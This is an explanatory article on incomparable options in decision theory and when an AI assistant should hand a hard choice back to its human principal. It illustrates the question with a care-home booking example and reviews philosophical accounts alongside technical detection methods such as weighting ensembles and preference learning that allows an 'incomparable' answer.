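# Deferring to human principals when an AI's options are incomparable

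## What incomparable options are, and what it means to defer

In decision theory and the philosophy of value, two options are incomparable for a chooser who neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. In the standard example, someone choosing a career finds life as a lawyer neither better nor worse than life as a musician, but is unwilling to call the two equally good. Economists and philosophers have discussed such cases since the 1950s. They now also matter for artificial intelligence, because AI systems choose on behalf of people. An AI system's principal is the person or body it acts for and whose instructions it follows.

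A system that ranks options by a single score always finds a winner or a tie. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that machines should instead recognise choices that have neither, and that a human should enter the process at that point. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) agrees that current AI agents miss these cases but does not think humans should take back control in every such case.

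### Preference, indifference and completeness

Someone who compares two options may prefer the first, prefer the second, or be indifferent. Indifference here means that the options are equally good, so any small improvement to one makes it better than the other. Standard decision theory assumes that one of these three attitudes holds for every pair of options, an assumption called completeness. If completeness fails, some pairs of options are incomparable, meaning that none of the three attitudes holds for them.

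Wang illustrates the difference with a shopper who prefers neither of two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges, the other with one apple and seven oranges. She may have no settled rate at which she would trade apples for oranges, in which case she is not indifferent between the bundles. An economist who assumes that preferences are complete must still conclude that she is indifferent.

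Some economists attribute such gaps to bounded rationality, meaning a shortage of information or reasoning power. Wang disagrees, citing Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even with a perfect forecast of what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, the student would find the choice just as hard, because he would still have no way to weigh one against the other.

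### The care-home example

An AI assistant has to reserve a place in a care home for its principal's father. The principal cares about how close the home is to the family and how good the care is, and the assistant has a score out of ten for each. Home A scores 8 for closeness and 4 for care, or (8, 4) for short. Home B scores (4, 7). The value of a home is

value = w × closeness + (1 − w) × care,

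where w is the weight on closeness. The principal's values do not fix w. They rule out a weight so low that family visits hardly count, or so high that the quality of care hardly counts, and they allow everything from 0.3 to 0.7. Each w in that range is an admissible weighting: one of the several ways of trading off the criteria that the principal's values allow.

| Weight on closeness (w) | A (8, 4) | B (4, 7) | A+ (8, 4.5) |
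|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.20 | 6.10 | 5.55 |
| 0.4 | 5.60 | 5.80 | 5.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 6.25 |
| 0.7 | 6.80 | 4.90 | 6.95 |

B scores higher at the low end of the range and A at the high end. They tie at w = 3/7, or about 0.43, where both score about 5.7. So the principal's values, as far as they go, rank neither home above the other.

The small-improvement test can show whether the two homes are equally good. If they were, anything better than A would also be better than B. Suppose home A hires another night nurse and its care score rises to 4.5. This improved version, A+, beats A on every admissible weighting, by between 0.15 and 0.35 points. But A+ does not beat B on every weighting, because at w = 0.3 it still trails B by more than half a point. A and B are therefore incomparable, not equally good.

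A different principal, whose values fix w at exactly 3/7, would be indifferent between A and B, because both score 5.7. Adding the night nurse would then be enough to decide the choice, since A+ scores 6.0. When options are incomparable, a large enough improvement can still decide the choice. If the care score at home A rose from 4 to 5.3, A would beat B on every admissible weighting.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at a version of the reasoning behind the test for preferences in 1954, and Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later applied it to value. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, applies the test to desserts. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judge neither tastier. A dollop of whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but you still don't judge it tastier than the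 sorbet. Chang chooses taste because you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to attribute the result to missing information.

Some critics explain this pattern by arguing that one option is always better, or the two are exactly equal, and that people cannot always tell which. Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so in a borderline case it is neither true nor false that A+ is better than B. Both groups can accept that people make the judgements Chang describes but deny that these judgements reveal a gap in value. An assistant would also face the pattern in the table if its principal had one exact weight in mind and the assistant did not know it, so uncertainty about the principal needs separate treatment.

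### Sets of weightings and maximal options

The care-home example illustrates a general way to represent incomplete preferences, which replaces the single ranking with a set of rankings and counts one option as better than another only if all of them place it higher. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) build their account of value on this rule in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. Their rankings are the permissible orderings of the options, each produced by an admissible assignment of weights. Two options are equally good if they rank level in all the permissible orderings. If the orderings differ over a pair, neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

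In the care-home case, two homes are equal only if they tie at every w from 0.3 to 0.7, which requires the same closeness score and the same care score. Exact indifference between two different homes therefore hardly ever arises when the weights can vary at all.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also treat incomparability as a matter of degree, measured by the proportion of orderings that favour one option. If every admissible weight counts equally, A ranks above B on about 68 per cent of the range, and A+ does on about 79 per cent. In their terms, A+ is closer than A to being better than B, but it is still not better. The 68 per cent is a share of the trade-offs that the principal's values permit. It is not the probability that A is the better home, because none of those trade-offs is the correct one for the assistant to discover.

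Economists have a theorem for the same idea under risk. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, start from the usual axioms for preferences over lotteries (options whose outcomes are a matter of chance) and drop completeness. They prove that a set of utility functions, U, can represent what is left. For lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

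With complete preferences one function would be enough. In the care-home example U contains one function for each w between 0.3 and 0.7.

A chooser with a set of weightings may have no best option but can still rule some out. An option is maximal if no other available option beats it on every admissible weighting. Suppose a third home, C, scores (9, 1) because it is very close to the family but badly run. C scores higher than A on closeness, so comparing them criterion by criterion would not eliminate it. But A beats C at every w up to 0.7, so C is not maximal. A and B are both maximal because neither beats the other on every admissible weighting.

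Maximality is a fairly weak filter, though. A middling home D at (5.5, 5.4) scores about 5.4 whatever the weight. It counts as maximal too, because it outscores A when w is 0.3 and B when w is 0.7, even though either A or B outscores it at every weight.

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, argues that reasoning can properly end with a maximal option, meaning one that is not worse than any other, even if the chooser has not found an option at least as good as every other. On his view, an assistant does nothing wrong by booking either A or B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang instead holds that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, and that "not worse" is merely the absence of one.

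### "Incommensurable", "incomparable" and "on a par"

Authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in conflicting ways, and the conflict affects what they recommend. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". She uses it to mean that two things share no unit of measurement. One of them can still be plainly better. For example, no unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. Wang, like Hájek and Rabinowicz, calls a pair such as A and B "incommensurable", and Raz uses the two words interchangeably.

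Chang calls two options "incomparable" only when no positive relation holds between them. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she claims that besides "better", "worse" and "equally good" there is a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". Options on a par can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity.

Chang's argument for the fourth relation can be applied to care homes. A home at (3, 4) is clearly comparable with B, at (4, 7), because B beats it on both criteria. Raising the first home's closeness a little at a time eventually brings it to (8, 4), the scores of home A. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so A must also be comparable with B. Since A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal, a fourth relation must hold between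 them. Critics attack the step about small changes, since a long enough series of them can add up to almost anything.

The weightings show that neither home is better and that the two are not equal, which makes them incomparable in the broad sense defined at the outset. A believer in parity can accept every number in the table, so the weightings don't settle whether the homes are on a par or incomparable in Chang's narrow sense. That distinction matters for the assistant. In *Human in the Loop!* Chang allows a machine to flip a coin between options that are incomparable in her narrow sense. If the options are on a par, she says, their relation to each other never permits a coin flip, though an outside consideration such as saving time might.

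### Deferring, asking, picking and refusing

Suppose the assistant has worked all this out and A and B are the homes with free places. It could defer, which means handing the decision itself to a human. The principal sees both homes' scores and says which one to book. In a 2024 talk, Ruth Chang suggested adding deferral to an AI system's possible outputs, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good", according to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). She called the design "the parity model of AI".

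Unlike deferring, asking a clarifying question leaves the choice with the assistant, which requests only information from the principal. The two can look alike in practice because the principal gets a message on their phone either way. For example, the assistant might ask how the family will travel and learn that the principal's mother has stopped driving, so closeness must get at least half the weight. That narrows the admissible range to 0.5–0.7. A is better at every weight in that range, so the assistant books A.

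The assistant could also pick, which means selecting an option without a reason to prefer it to its rival. *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing* credits the contrast between picking and choosing to the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, who speak of choosing only when a difference in a person's preferences determines what she takes. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* also distinguishes picking from drawing lots or tossing a coin. The distinction matters little for the assistant, since either way it has no reason to favour the home it books. Whether picking is acceptable seems to depend heavily on the stakes. Wang finds it entirely appropriate for deciding between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but unfitting for Sartre's student. The decision about a father's care home is surely closer to the student's.

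Finally, the assistant could refuse to act and book nothing. This also has consequences, even though it can look cautious. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging, which he calls "decisional inescapability". If other families take both places while the assistant holds back, the father has no home. His daughter or son would presumably rank that outcome below both A and B on every admissible weighting, in which case refusing is not even a maximal option. The result is the same if the assistant defers and nobody answers before the deadline.

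In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, Chang says AI systems should present hard cases to humans, who can settle them by committing to an option. She calls the ability to recognise such cases necessary for alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Wang replies that a self-driving car may meet many hard choices during a drive and would be dangerous if it returned each one to the person behind the wheel. The care home decision lies somewhere between choosing a career and changing lanes. It is grave, there are probably some days to make it, and the principal may be no better able than the assistant to say how much an hour's drive should count against better nursing. Should the assistant stop and ask just because it finds that A and B are incomparable?

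## Incomparability and uncertainty about what the principal wants

That depends partly on why the assistant cannot rank the two homes. Suppose the principal is the father's daughter. On one reading, she gives closeness a definite weight, say 0.6, but the assistant knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. On the other, she has no single weight, and the range from 0.3 to 0.7 fully describes what she wants.

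If she has a hidden weight of 0.6, home A is better by her own values, at 6.4 points against 5.2. The assistant can be wrong about this, and it can treat its ignorance like any other risk. If it considers every weight in the range equally likely, there is a 68 per cent chance that A is the better home. The expected scores are 6.0 for A and 5.5 for B, provided a point is worth the same to her at every weight. An assistant that could learn nothing more would book A. If she has no single weight, the assistant has nothing to be wrong about. The averages of 6.0 and 5.5 are then only the scores at a weight of 0.5, which fits her values no better than any other weight in the range.

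Wang distinguishes these two kinds of hardness as epistemic (from missing information) and axiological (from the values themselves). He imagines ethics experts who agree about every value and are certain that no single set of precise weights is correct. They have no uncertainty, yet they still cannot rank some options. The daughter with a hidden weight is at the opposite extreme. The assistant needs a way to tell which case it is in, and four tests look promising.

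### Would full information settle the matter?

Sometimes a choice is hard only because a score is wrong. If a new inspection report lowered home B's care score from 7 to 5.5, A would be better at every admissible weight. So the assistant should check its facts about the homes before it concludes anything about the daughter. But even when it has all the facts of this kind, the choice may be just as hard, as it was for Sartre's student.

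But full information would have to cover the daughter as well as the homes. If she has a hidden weight, learning it would settle the matter, but if she has none, there is no such fact to learn. The assistant would therefore have to know whether she has one before it could say how the test comes out. In practice, it can exhaust only the facts it can obtain. If the daughter had a weight of 0.6 but had never faced a choice that revealed it, the assistant would be in the same position as if she had no weight.

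Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, replies that people need only "practical certainty", meaning enough confidence given what is at stake, rather than complete knowledge. Someone walking to the bus stop can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, but the same confidence may not be enough for the gas stove. Chang thinks people can reach this kind of certainty about hard choices too. She argues that if the decisive facts were always out of reach, agonising would be pointless and we might as well toss a coin. That doesn't seem to follow, because careful thought can improve the odds of a good choice without making anyone certain. Chang calls her grounds "by no means conclusive", but an assistant could still use her standard. It would have to check more before declaring two care homes incomparable than it would for two restaurants.

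### Does the pair survive a small improvement?

Adding a night nurse to home A did not make it better than B on every admissible weighting. An assistant that just doesn't know which weighting the daughter uses would get the same result. Running the test on its own verdicts therefore shows only how much it knows, so it has to run the test on the daughter's verdicts instead.

Even her judgments can mislead. Suppose she has a definite weight of 0.42 but cannot reliably detect a gap of less than 0.3 points between two homes.

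| Comparison | Actual gap at w = 0.42 | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B ahead by 0.06 | Neither is better |
| A+ and A | A+ ahead by 0.29 | A+ is better |
| A+ and B | A+ ahead by 0.23 | Neither is better |

She easily judges A+ better than A, because it is the same home with an extra nurse. Her answers exactly match the pattern for incomparability, yet she has a complete ranking, with A+ first, B second and A third.

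*Hard Choices* recommends trying a larger improvement when the first one falls within the margin of error. If home A's care score rose from 4 to 5, this daughter would see that A beats B, because the gap would be about half a point. A daughter whose weights really ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 would still be unable to rank the two, since B would stay ahead at the bottom of her range. The larger the improvement that still leaves a pair unranked, the less plausible it is that poor discrimination explains the result. But the daughter's margin of error is hard to estimate, and it is likely to be widest when the options are very different, because people find those comparisons the most difficult.

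### Does her own report settle it?

On some questions, a person's own judgment is nearly conclusive. *Hard Choices* gives the example of a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. If she judges that neither would hurt less and that they would not hurt equally, it is hard to see what hidden fact could prove her wrong. Memory can still interfere. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that someone comparing coffee with tea may have half forgotten the coffee by the time she tastes the tea. Chang responded by using the example of two dresses instead, which a person can see side by side.

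The daughter has this sort of authority over how tiring she finds the drive, but not over whether her father would be happier at A. Chang concedes that people lack it in most significant life choices. To show that a report can still deserve some weight, Chang describes an appointments committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, on the talent in their published work. The members read everything, argue about it, collect outside opinions and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says they have positive evidence for that conclusion, beyond having failed to find a winner. The assistant should likewise give more weight to "I've looked hard at both and neither is better" than to "I can't tell".

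The more considered report could still be mistaken. Suppose the daughter makes it, but the assistant then asks her about a dozen other pairs of homes and all her answers fit a weight of 0.6, including some that would have gone the other way at 0.5 or 0.7. She probably has a weight she isn't aware of. Someone with no ranking can just as easily make the opposite mistake and say "I don't know", because people ordinarily say that when they are stuck. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" box to a survey would help much, since respondents would first have to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference.

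### Do her answers stay the same?

If the daughter's weight is 0.6, A leads by 1.2 points and she should name it every time. If she has no ranking and the assistant presses her to name a home, she might say A on Monday and B on Thursday. She might also do this if her weight is 0.42, because the homes are then only 0.06 points apart and a slight change of mood could reverse her answer.

Stable answers are ambiguous too. She may be repeating what she remembers saying on Monday, or she may have made up her mind since then, which Wang thinks people can do by deliberating, even without new information. He makes a similar point about records of choices. If he books a trip to Lisbon and not Barcelona, the booking doesn't show whether he preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after finding the choice hard.

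The assistant would learn more by asking repeatedly, both with and without the small improvement. Suppose the daughter's weight is 0.42 and her estimate of the gap between two homes varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. She would choose A over B about 42 per cent of the time, and A+ (A with the night nurse) over B about 78 per cent of the time. If she instead used a different admissible weight each day, all equally likely, the night nurse would raise the figure only from 68 to 79 per cent. The size of the increase distinguishes the two cases in principle, but nobody can ask a worried daughter the same question fifty times.

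### Four accounts of hard cases

None of these tests is decisive, and philosophers disagree about what a perfect test would find. An argument by Chang shows where they differ. Suppose the lawyer's salary changes one dollar at a time in the choice between law and music. Law is the better career if the salary is high enough and the worse one if it is low enough. If a single dollar can never turn law from worse into better, then at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn it from worse into better.

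Epistemicists reject the premise about the dollar. They think one particular dollar does make the difference, but nobody can find out which. *Parity versus Ignorance*, which defends this view, argues that hard choices are hard because the chooser is irresolvably ignorant of how the options compare. The view is attractively simple because it needs only one hidden point at which law becomes better than music. Anyone who believes in a range of salaries where neither career is better needs two boundaries, one at each end, and it is no easier to believe that a single dollar crosses either of those. Epistemicists can add that because people are bad at detecting small differences, they should expect to be ignorant near the crossing point, even about their own preferences.

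Chang answers that epistemicists must then say that careful people, like the members of her committee, repeatedly make the same mistake, and must explain why. Poor discrimination seems a good explanation when a hundred dollars doesn't settle the matter, but it is a weaker one when even ten thousand dollars doesn't.

If epistemicism is true, an assistant should gather information for as long as that helps and then act on its best estimate, which here favours A. Epistemicism gives it no special reason to halt. If the ignorance is irresolvable, the daughter may be no more able to resolve it than the assistant is.

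John Broome thinks incomparability comes from the vagueness of the word "better". In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares staying in France with a range of ways of leaving, from a safe passage to Britain down to one that will probably fail. "Leaving is better" is definitely true for the safest passage and definitely false for the riskiest. In between, it is true on some sharpenings of "better" (acceptable ways of making the word precise) and false on others. Since "better" is vague anyway, Broome asks whether we also need cases where it is definitely false that either option is better and definitely false that they are equal.

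Broome used to rule such cases out with what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries and cares about nothing else. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies both that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large, and that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

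Broome's remaining case rests partly on gradation. As the passage to Britain gets safer, leaving seems to come steadily closer to being better than staying. Vagueness explains this because more and more sharpenings favour leaving, whereas nothing seems to change within a zone where leaving is definitely not better. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive. Hájek and Rabinowicz can also accommodate it without appealing to vagueness, since on their account the night nurse increases the share of admissible weightings that favour home A.

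If Broome is right, the assistant should help the daughter sharpen the concept, perhaps by asking what would make a home good for her father in particular. If it has to choose alone, it can use a rule that Andersson and Herlitz attribute to Broome, under which an option is a rational choice if it is at least as good as every alternative on at least one permissible sharpening. This rule is stricter than maximality because it allows A and B but excludes the middling home D, which was maximal even though A or B outscored it at every weight. *Hard Choices* objects that if a choice were merely indeterminate, resolving it arbitrarily would always be rational, which leaves out what makes such choices hard. That objection will persuade those who already feel that a coin toss would be wrong for the care home, but a defender of vagueness can reply that the stakes explain the feeling.

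On Chang's account, the two careers are on a par at the middle salaries. The assistant isn't missing any information and no term needs a more precise meaning, so it should stop and leave the choice to someone who can commit to an option. This is the only one of the four accounts that recommends stopping because of how the options themselves are related. But Chang argues for parity by ruling out ignorance, vagueness and incomparability in her narrow sense, so her case is only as strong as her arguments against those alternatives.

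For Hájek and Rabinowicz, the permissible rankings disagree over an incommensurable pair, and each can have its own switching point. At a weight of 0.3, home A overtakes B once its care score reaches about 5.3, while at 0.5 it needs only 3. They support their account by pointing out that hesitation comes in degrees, which a single yes-or-no category of incommensurable pairs would miss. People may be completely stuck when asked whether Einstein was more of a genius than Bach. They find it a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and they have no doubt about favouring him over Salieri.

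Their account suggests that a machine may choose within the permitted range, with two complications. First, the rankings are permissible for the daughter, and the fact that she is permitted to prefer either home doesn't by itself permit the assistant to choose for her. The second complication arises when choices come in sequence, as in this example adapted from Broome's puzzle about Sartre's student. Suppose the assistant turns down B today and reserves A. Tomorrow home B offers the place again, but its care score has dropped to 6.5. Neither home beats the other on every weighting, so the assistant may switch. It would then have booked a worse version of a home it could have had the day before, although each step looked permissible. An assistant that chooses within the range therefore has to remember what it has turned down.

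### When the principal is partly undecided and the system partly ignorant

Most real cases probably involve both incomparability and uncertainty. The daughter may have no exact weight, but her range may be narrower than the assistant's estimate of it. If her range runs from 0.45 to 0.6, A is better for her, because it wins at every weight above 0.43. The assistant can only place her somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so the options look incomparable to it even though they aren't for her. If her range runs from 0.35 to 0.5, the options are incomparable for her, and they will remain so even after the assistant has learned everything about her.

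The assistant can represent this by assigning probabilities to ranges instead of single weights. Say it gives a 50 per cent chance to 0.45–0.6, 30 per cent to 0.35–0.5 and 20 per cent to 0.3–0.4. Then there is a 50 per cent chance that A is better for her, a 20 per cent chance that B is, and a 30 per cent chance that neither is. A single score for how strongly the evidence favours A would hide the 30 per cent chance that no further fact about her would rank the homes. Even these ranges are too precise, since the daughter's values are unlikely to allow a weight of exactly 0.35 and forbid 0.34. The ends of her range are presumably vague, whether or not the middle is.

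An assistant does not need to untangle every mixed case. If her range ran from 0.42 to 0.7, A would be better on about 97 per cent of it. She would probably say that A is better, and an assistant that accepted this would do little harm. Hájek and Rabinowicz call such an option "almost better" and suspect that people often mistake it for a better one.

The assistant can often send the daughter the same message whether it faces ignorance or incomparability. It sends her the two sets of scores, she replies "A", and it books A without knowing whether she reported a preference or formed one on the spot. The difference matters when she replies "I really don't know" or doesn't reply at all. If she has a hidden weight, a few questions about visits and driving may still uncover it, and the assistant can use the expected scores as a sensible default in the meantime. If she has no weight, the assistant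 would be pressing her for a number that doesn't exist by asking more questions of that kind. She may say "call it fifty-fifty" just to end the conversation, and the assistant would then use a weight of 0.5 for every later decision about her father's care.

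## How a system could detect incomparability

An assistant that has recorded a weight of 0.5 will never again find the two homes hard to rank and will book A. To know when to stop and ask, it needs a signal that distinguishes pairs the daughter's values leave unranked from pairs they rank or make equal. Wang argues that current AI agents lack such a signal because their designers build them as optimisers. He calls this the identification problem.

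### Single scores

A system that gives each option a single score can't represent incomparability, because any two scores are either equal or unequal. One of Wang's examples is the planner in a self-driving car, which picks a trajectory by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios. Nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk, but the planner still identifies one trajectory as best at every step.

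Flagging any two options whose scores are close wouldn't reliably detect incomparability, because a small gap at one weight doesn't show whether the order would reverse at another. At a weight of 0.5, A and B are 0.5 points apart, so the assistant would have to set the margin to at least 0.5 points to flag them. It would then also flag A and A+, the version of home A with an extra night nurse, because A+ scores only 0.25 points more than A, although nobody who cares about care quality could hesitate between them.

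### Pareto optimality

An option is Pareto optimal if no alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The test needs no weights, so it can leave options unranked, but it leaves far too many unranked. Suppose home E scores (7.9, 9) because it is one street further away than A and much better run. E beats A by at least 1.4 points at every admissible weight, but both homes are Pareto optimal because A is slightly closer. Wang makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option offers something the other lacks, so both are Pareto optimal, even though the choice is not hard.

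Comparing options on more criteria leaves more pairs unranked. If two homes had random, independent scores on k criteria, the chance that neither beat the other on all of them would be 1 − 2^(1−k). That is 50 per cent with two criteria, 94 per cent with five and 99.8 per cent with ten. Real criteria are often correlated, so the true figures will differ, but an assistant that compared homes on ten criteria and asked about every unranked pair would ask about almost every pair.

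The test also can't distinguish incomparability from indifference. A principal with a weight of exactly 3/7 finds A and B equally good, and both are Pareto optimal for her too.

Wang accepts that engineers mostly use Pareto methods to narrow down options rather than to detect incomparability. He cites a simulation of liver allocation in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues compared hundreds of policies on total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance. They eliminated policies that did worse than another on every count and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The assistant could use the test in the same way to discard homes that are both further away and worse run than another.

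### Entropy

Many AI systems produce a probability for each possible output, and entropy measures how evenly they spread those probabilities. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A 50/50 split between two options has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, and a 10/90 split has about 0.47 bits. Wang objects to treating high entropy as a sign of a hard choice, because ignorance and equality produce it too. The entropy would be 1 bit whether an assistant split its probabilities evenly between A and B because the daughter finds them equally good, because it hasn't learned her hidden weight, or because her values permit either.

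Entropy can also be low when a choice is hard. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, putting the same 14 choices to each model 60 times. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while the eight models in the comparison did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human figure pools many people who may each have been consistent. Still, a system that asked its principals only when entropy was high would rarely have asked about these cases, even where people disagreed.

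### Several weightings at once

Wang's own proposal takes up an analogy from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. It works as follows:

1. The designer builds several reward models, meaning functions that each give every option a single score. They use the same objectives but slightly different weights, and each set of weights is one that the principal's values permit.
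2. Each model scores the available options separately.
3. If all the models rank the same option first, the agent prefers it.
4. If all of them score two options equally, the agent is indifferent.
5. If they disagree about which option is best, the agent flags the choice as hard.

This ensemble requires its members to be unanimous, whereas most ensembles in machine learning combine outputs by voting or averaging. Suppose the assistant has five models, with weights on closeness of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The first two rank B higher and the other three rank A higher. Under a majority vote, the assistant would book A, but under the unanimity rule it flags the pair. When home A adds the night nurse, the split becomes four to one in favour of A, and the assistant still flags the pair, as the small-improvement test requires.

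| Pair | Single score at w = 0.5 | Pareto test | Five weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ (8, 4.5) and A (8, 4) | A+ better | A+ better | A+ better |
| E (7.9, 9) and A (8, 4) | E better | Unranked | E better |
| A (8, 4) and B (4, 7) | A better | Unranked | Unranked |
| A+ (8, 4.5) and B (4, 7) | A+ better | Unranked | Unranked |
| Two homes with identical scores | Equal | Equal | Equal |

The other two tests are extreme cases of this one. If the range of weights shrinks to a point, the ensemble becomes a single score and never flags anything. If the range stretches from 0 to 1, the ensemble becomes, in effect, the Pareto test. The test therefore works only if the designer chooses the right range, and Wang doesn't explain how to find it. Three models with weights of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 would all choose A, because B wins only below 0.43, and the assistant would have no sign that it had missed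 a hard choice.

Wang does not test whether the ensemble is technically feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. For explicit scores like these, the extra computation is trivial. The gap between two homes' scores changes at a constant rate as w changes, so two models at 0.3 and 0.7 flag the same pairs as a thousand models spaced from 0.3 to 0.7. The extra computation matters more if each member is a large neural network.

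A language model might be able to supply the different rankings itself. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied models that prefer one item to a second and the second to a third, yet prefer the third to the first. Researchers usually treat such cycles as random noise around one ranking, but a mixture of rankings can produce them systematically. If a model uses the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY a third of the time each, it will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. Across seven models and four tasks, Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture often explained the inconsistencies better than a single ranking did. This makes Wang's design seem less unusual. However, a model's rankings come from its training, and there is no reason to expect them to match the range that this daughter's values allow.

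### When the models disagree because data are short

Engineers already use disagreement within an ensemble as a warning, usually of ignorance. They train several models on the same limited data, and where the models differ, the data haven't settled the answer. An assistant that estimated the daughter's weight from a few of her past choices could have models at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and their outputs would look just like those of an ensemble built from permissible weights.

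Wang draws a similar contrast with robust optimisation, a method for choosing well when some quantity is uncertain. Robust optimisation assumes there is a hidden correct set of weights, while his ensemble assumes there isn't one. He also says that robust optimisation works with continuous ranges of weights and his ensemble with a set of precise ones, but that difference seems minor, since the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is continuous too.

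More data can help separate the two cases. Suppose the daughter has a hidden weight of 0.6, and each of her answers gives the assistant an estimate of it with a standard deviation of 0.2. After four answers, models spread two standard errors either side of 0.6 would run from 0.4 to 0.8, and the lowest would favour B. After 25 answers they would run from 0.52 to 0.68 and all of them would favour A, because the disagreement came from ignorance and the extra answers removed it.

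If she has no single weight, whether the disagreement persists depends on what the assistant is fitting. Suppose her range is 0.3 to 0.7 and she answers each question with whichever weight in that range comes to mind. If each model in the ensemble has to fit a single weight, they will all converge on the average, 0.5. After 100 answers they would agree that A is better, and the extra data would have hidden a real gap in her preferences.

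To avoid this, the assistant has to estimate a lowest and a highest weight instead of a single number. As she answers more questions, the two estimates should converge if she has a hidden weight and settle near 0.3 and 0.7 if she doesn't. Careless answers would also widen the estimated range, so the assistant needs to measure her error rate separately. It could include a few pairs in which one home is both closer and better run, since any wrong answer there must be a slip. Even so, forced choices are an awkward way to learn about a range, because she can't say directly that neither home is better.

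### Letting the principal answer "incomparable"

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people report incomparability. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two examples of a system's behaviour, and the system infers from many comparisons what it should try to achieve. The usual methods assume that the person always either prefers one example or is indifferent. When people can't choose, a common practice is to discard the comparison. Drago and colleagues keep it and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable.

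Their model assumes that the person scores each option separately on each of d objectives. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each one, so that for A against B the leads are 4 and −3. Each answer then gets a strength:

- first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γ × |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its strength. The parameters α and β measure how readily the person calls options equivalent or incomparable in general, and γ measures how much a conflict between the objectives makes the person more likely to answer "incomparable".

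This is closely related to a set of weightings. When β is zero, "first is better" is more likely than "incomparable" exactly when the first option wins at every weight within γ/√2 of one half. The daughter's range of 0.3 to 0.7 corresponds to a γ of about 0.28. With that γ and an α of 0.5, she would call A and B incomparable about 51 per cent of the time, choose A 21 per cent and choose B 8 per cent. Between E and A she would choose E about 72 per cent of the time, so a trivial conflict doesn't outweigh a clear advantage, whereas in the Pareto test it does.

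Drago and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a system's predicted answers and the person's real ones, provided the system finds the version of the model that best fits such answers. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

Finding the best fit is the hard part. With two or more objectives, any model that treats incomparability sensibly produces an optimisation problem that can have local optima, where a standard search can stop too early. If it does, the bound gains a term proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable", and more data doesn't reduce that term. The term comes from the search procedure, but it could easily be mistaken for the permanent disagreement that arises when a person has no single weight. For two objectives, there is a method that avoids this problem.

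A good fit might still not reveal what the person cares about. With two objectives, the answers determine the person's scores except for which objective is which and how large the conflicts between them are. Doubling every conflict and halving γ would produce the same answers, so the assistant could infer the width of the daughter's range from γ only if it already knew how she scored the homes. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same answers, and beyond three the guarantees become empty. The system also has to know the number of objectives in advance.

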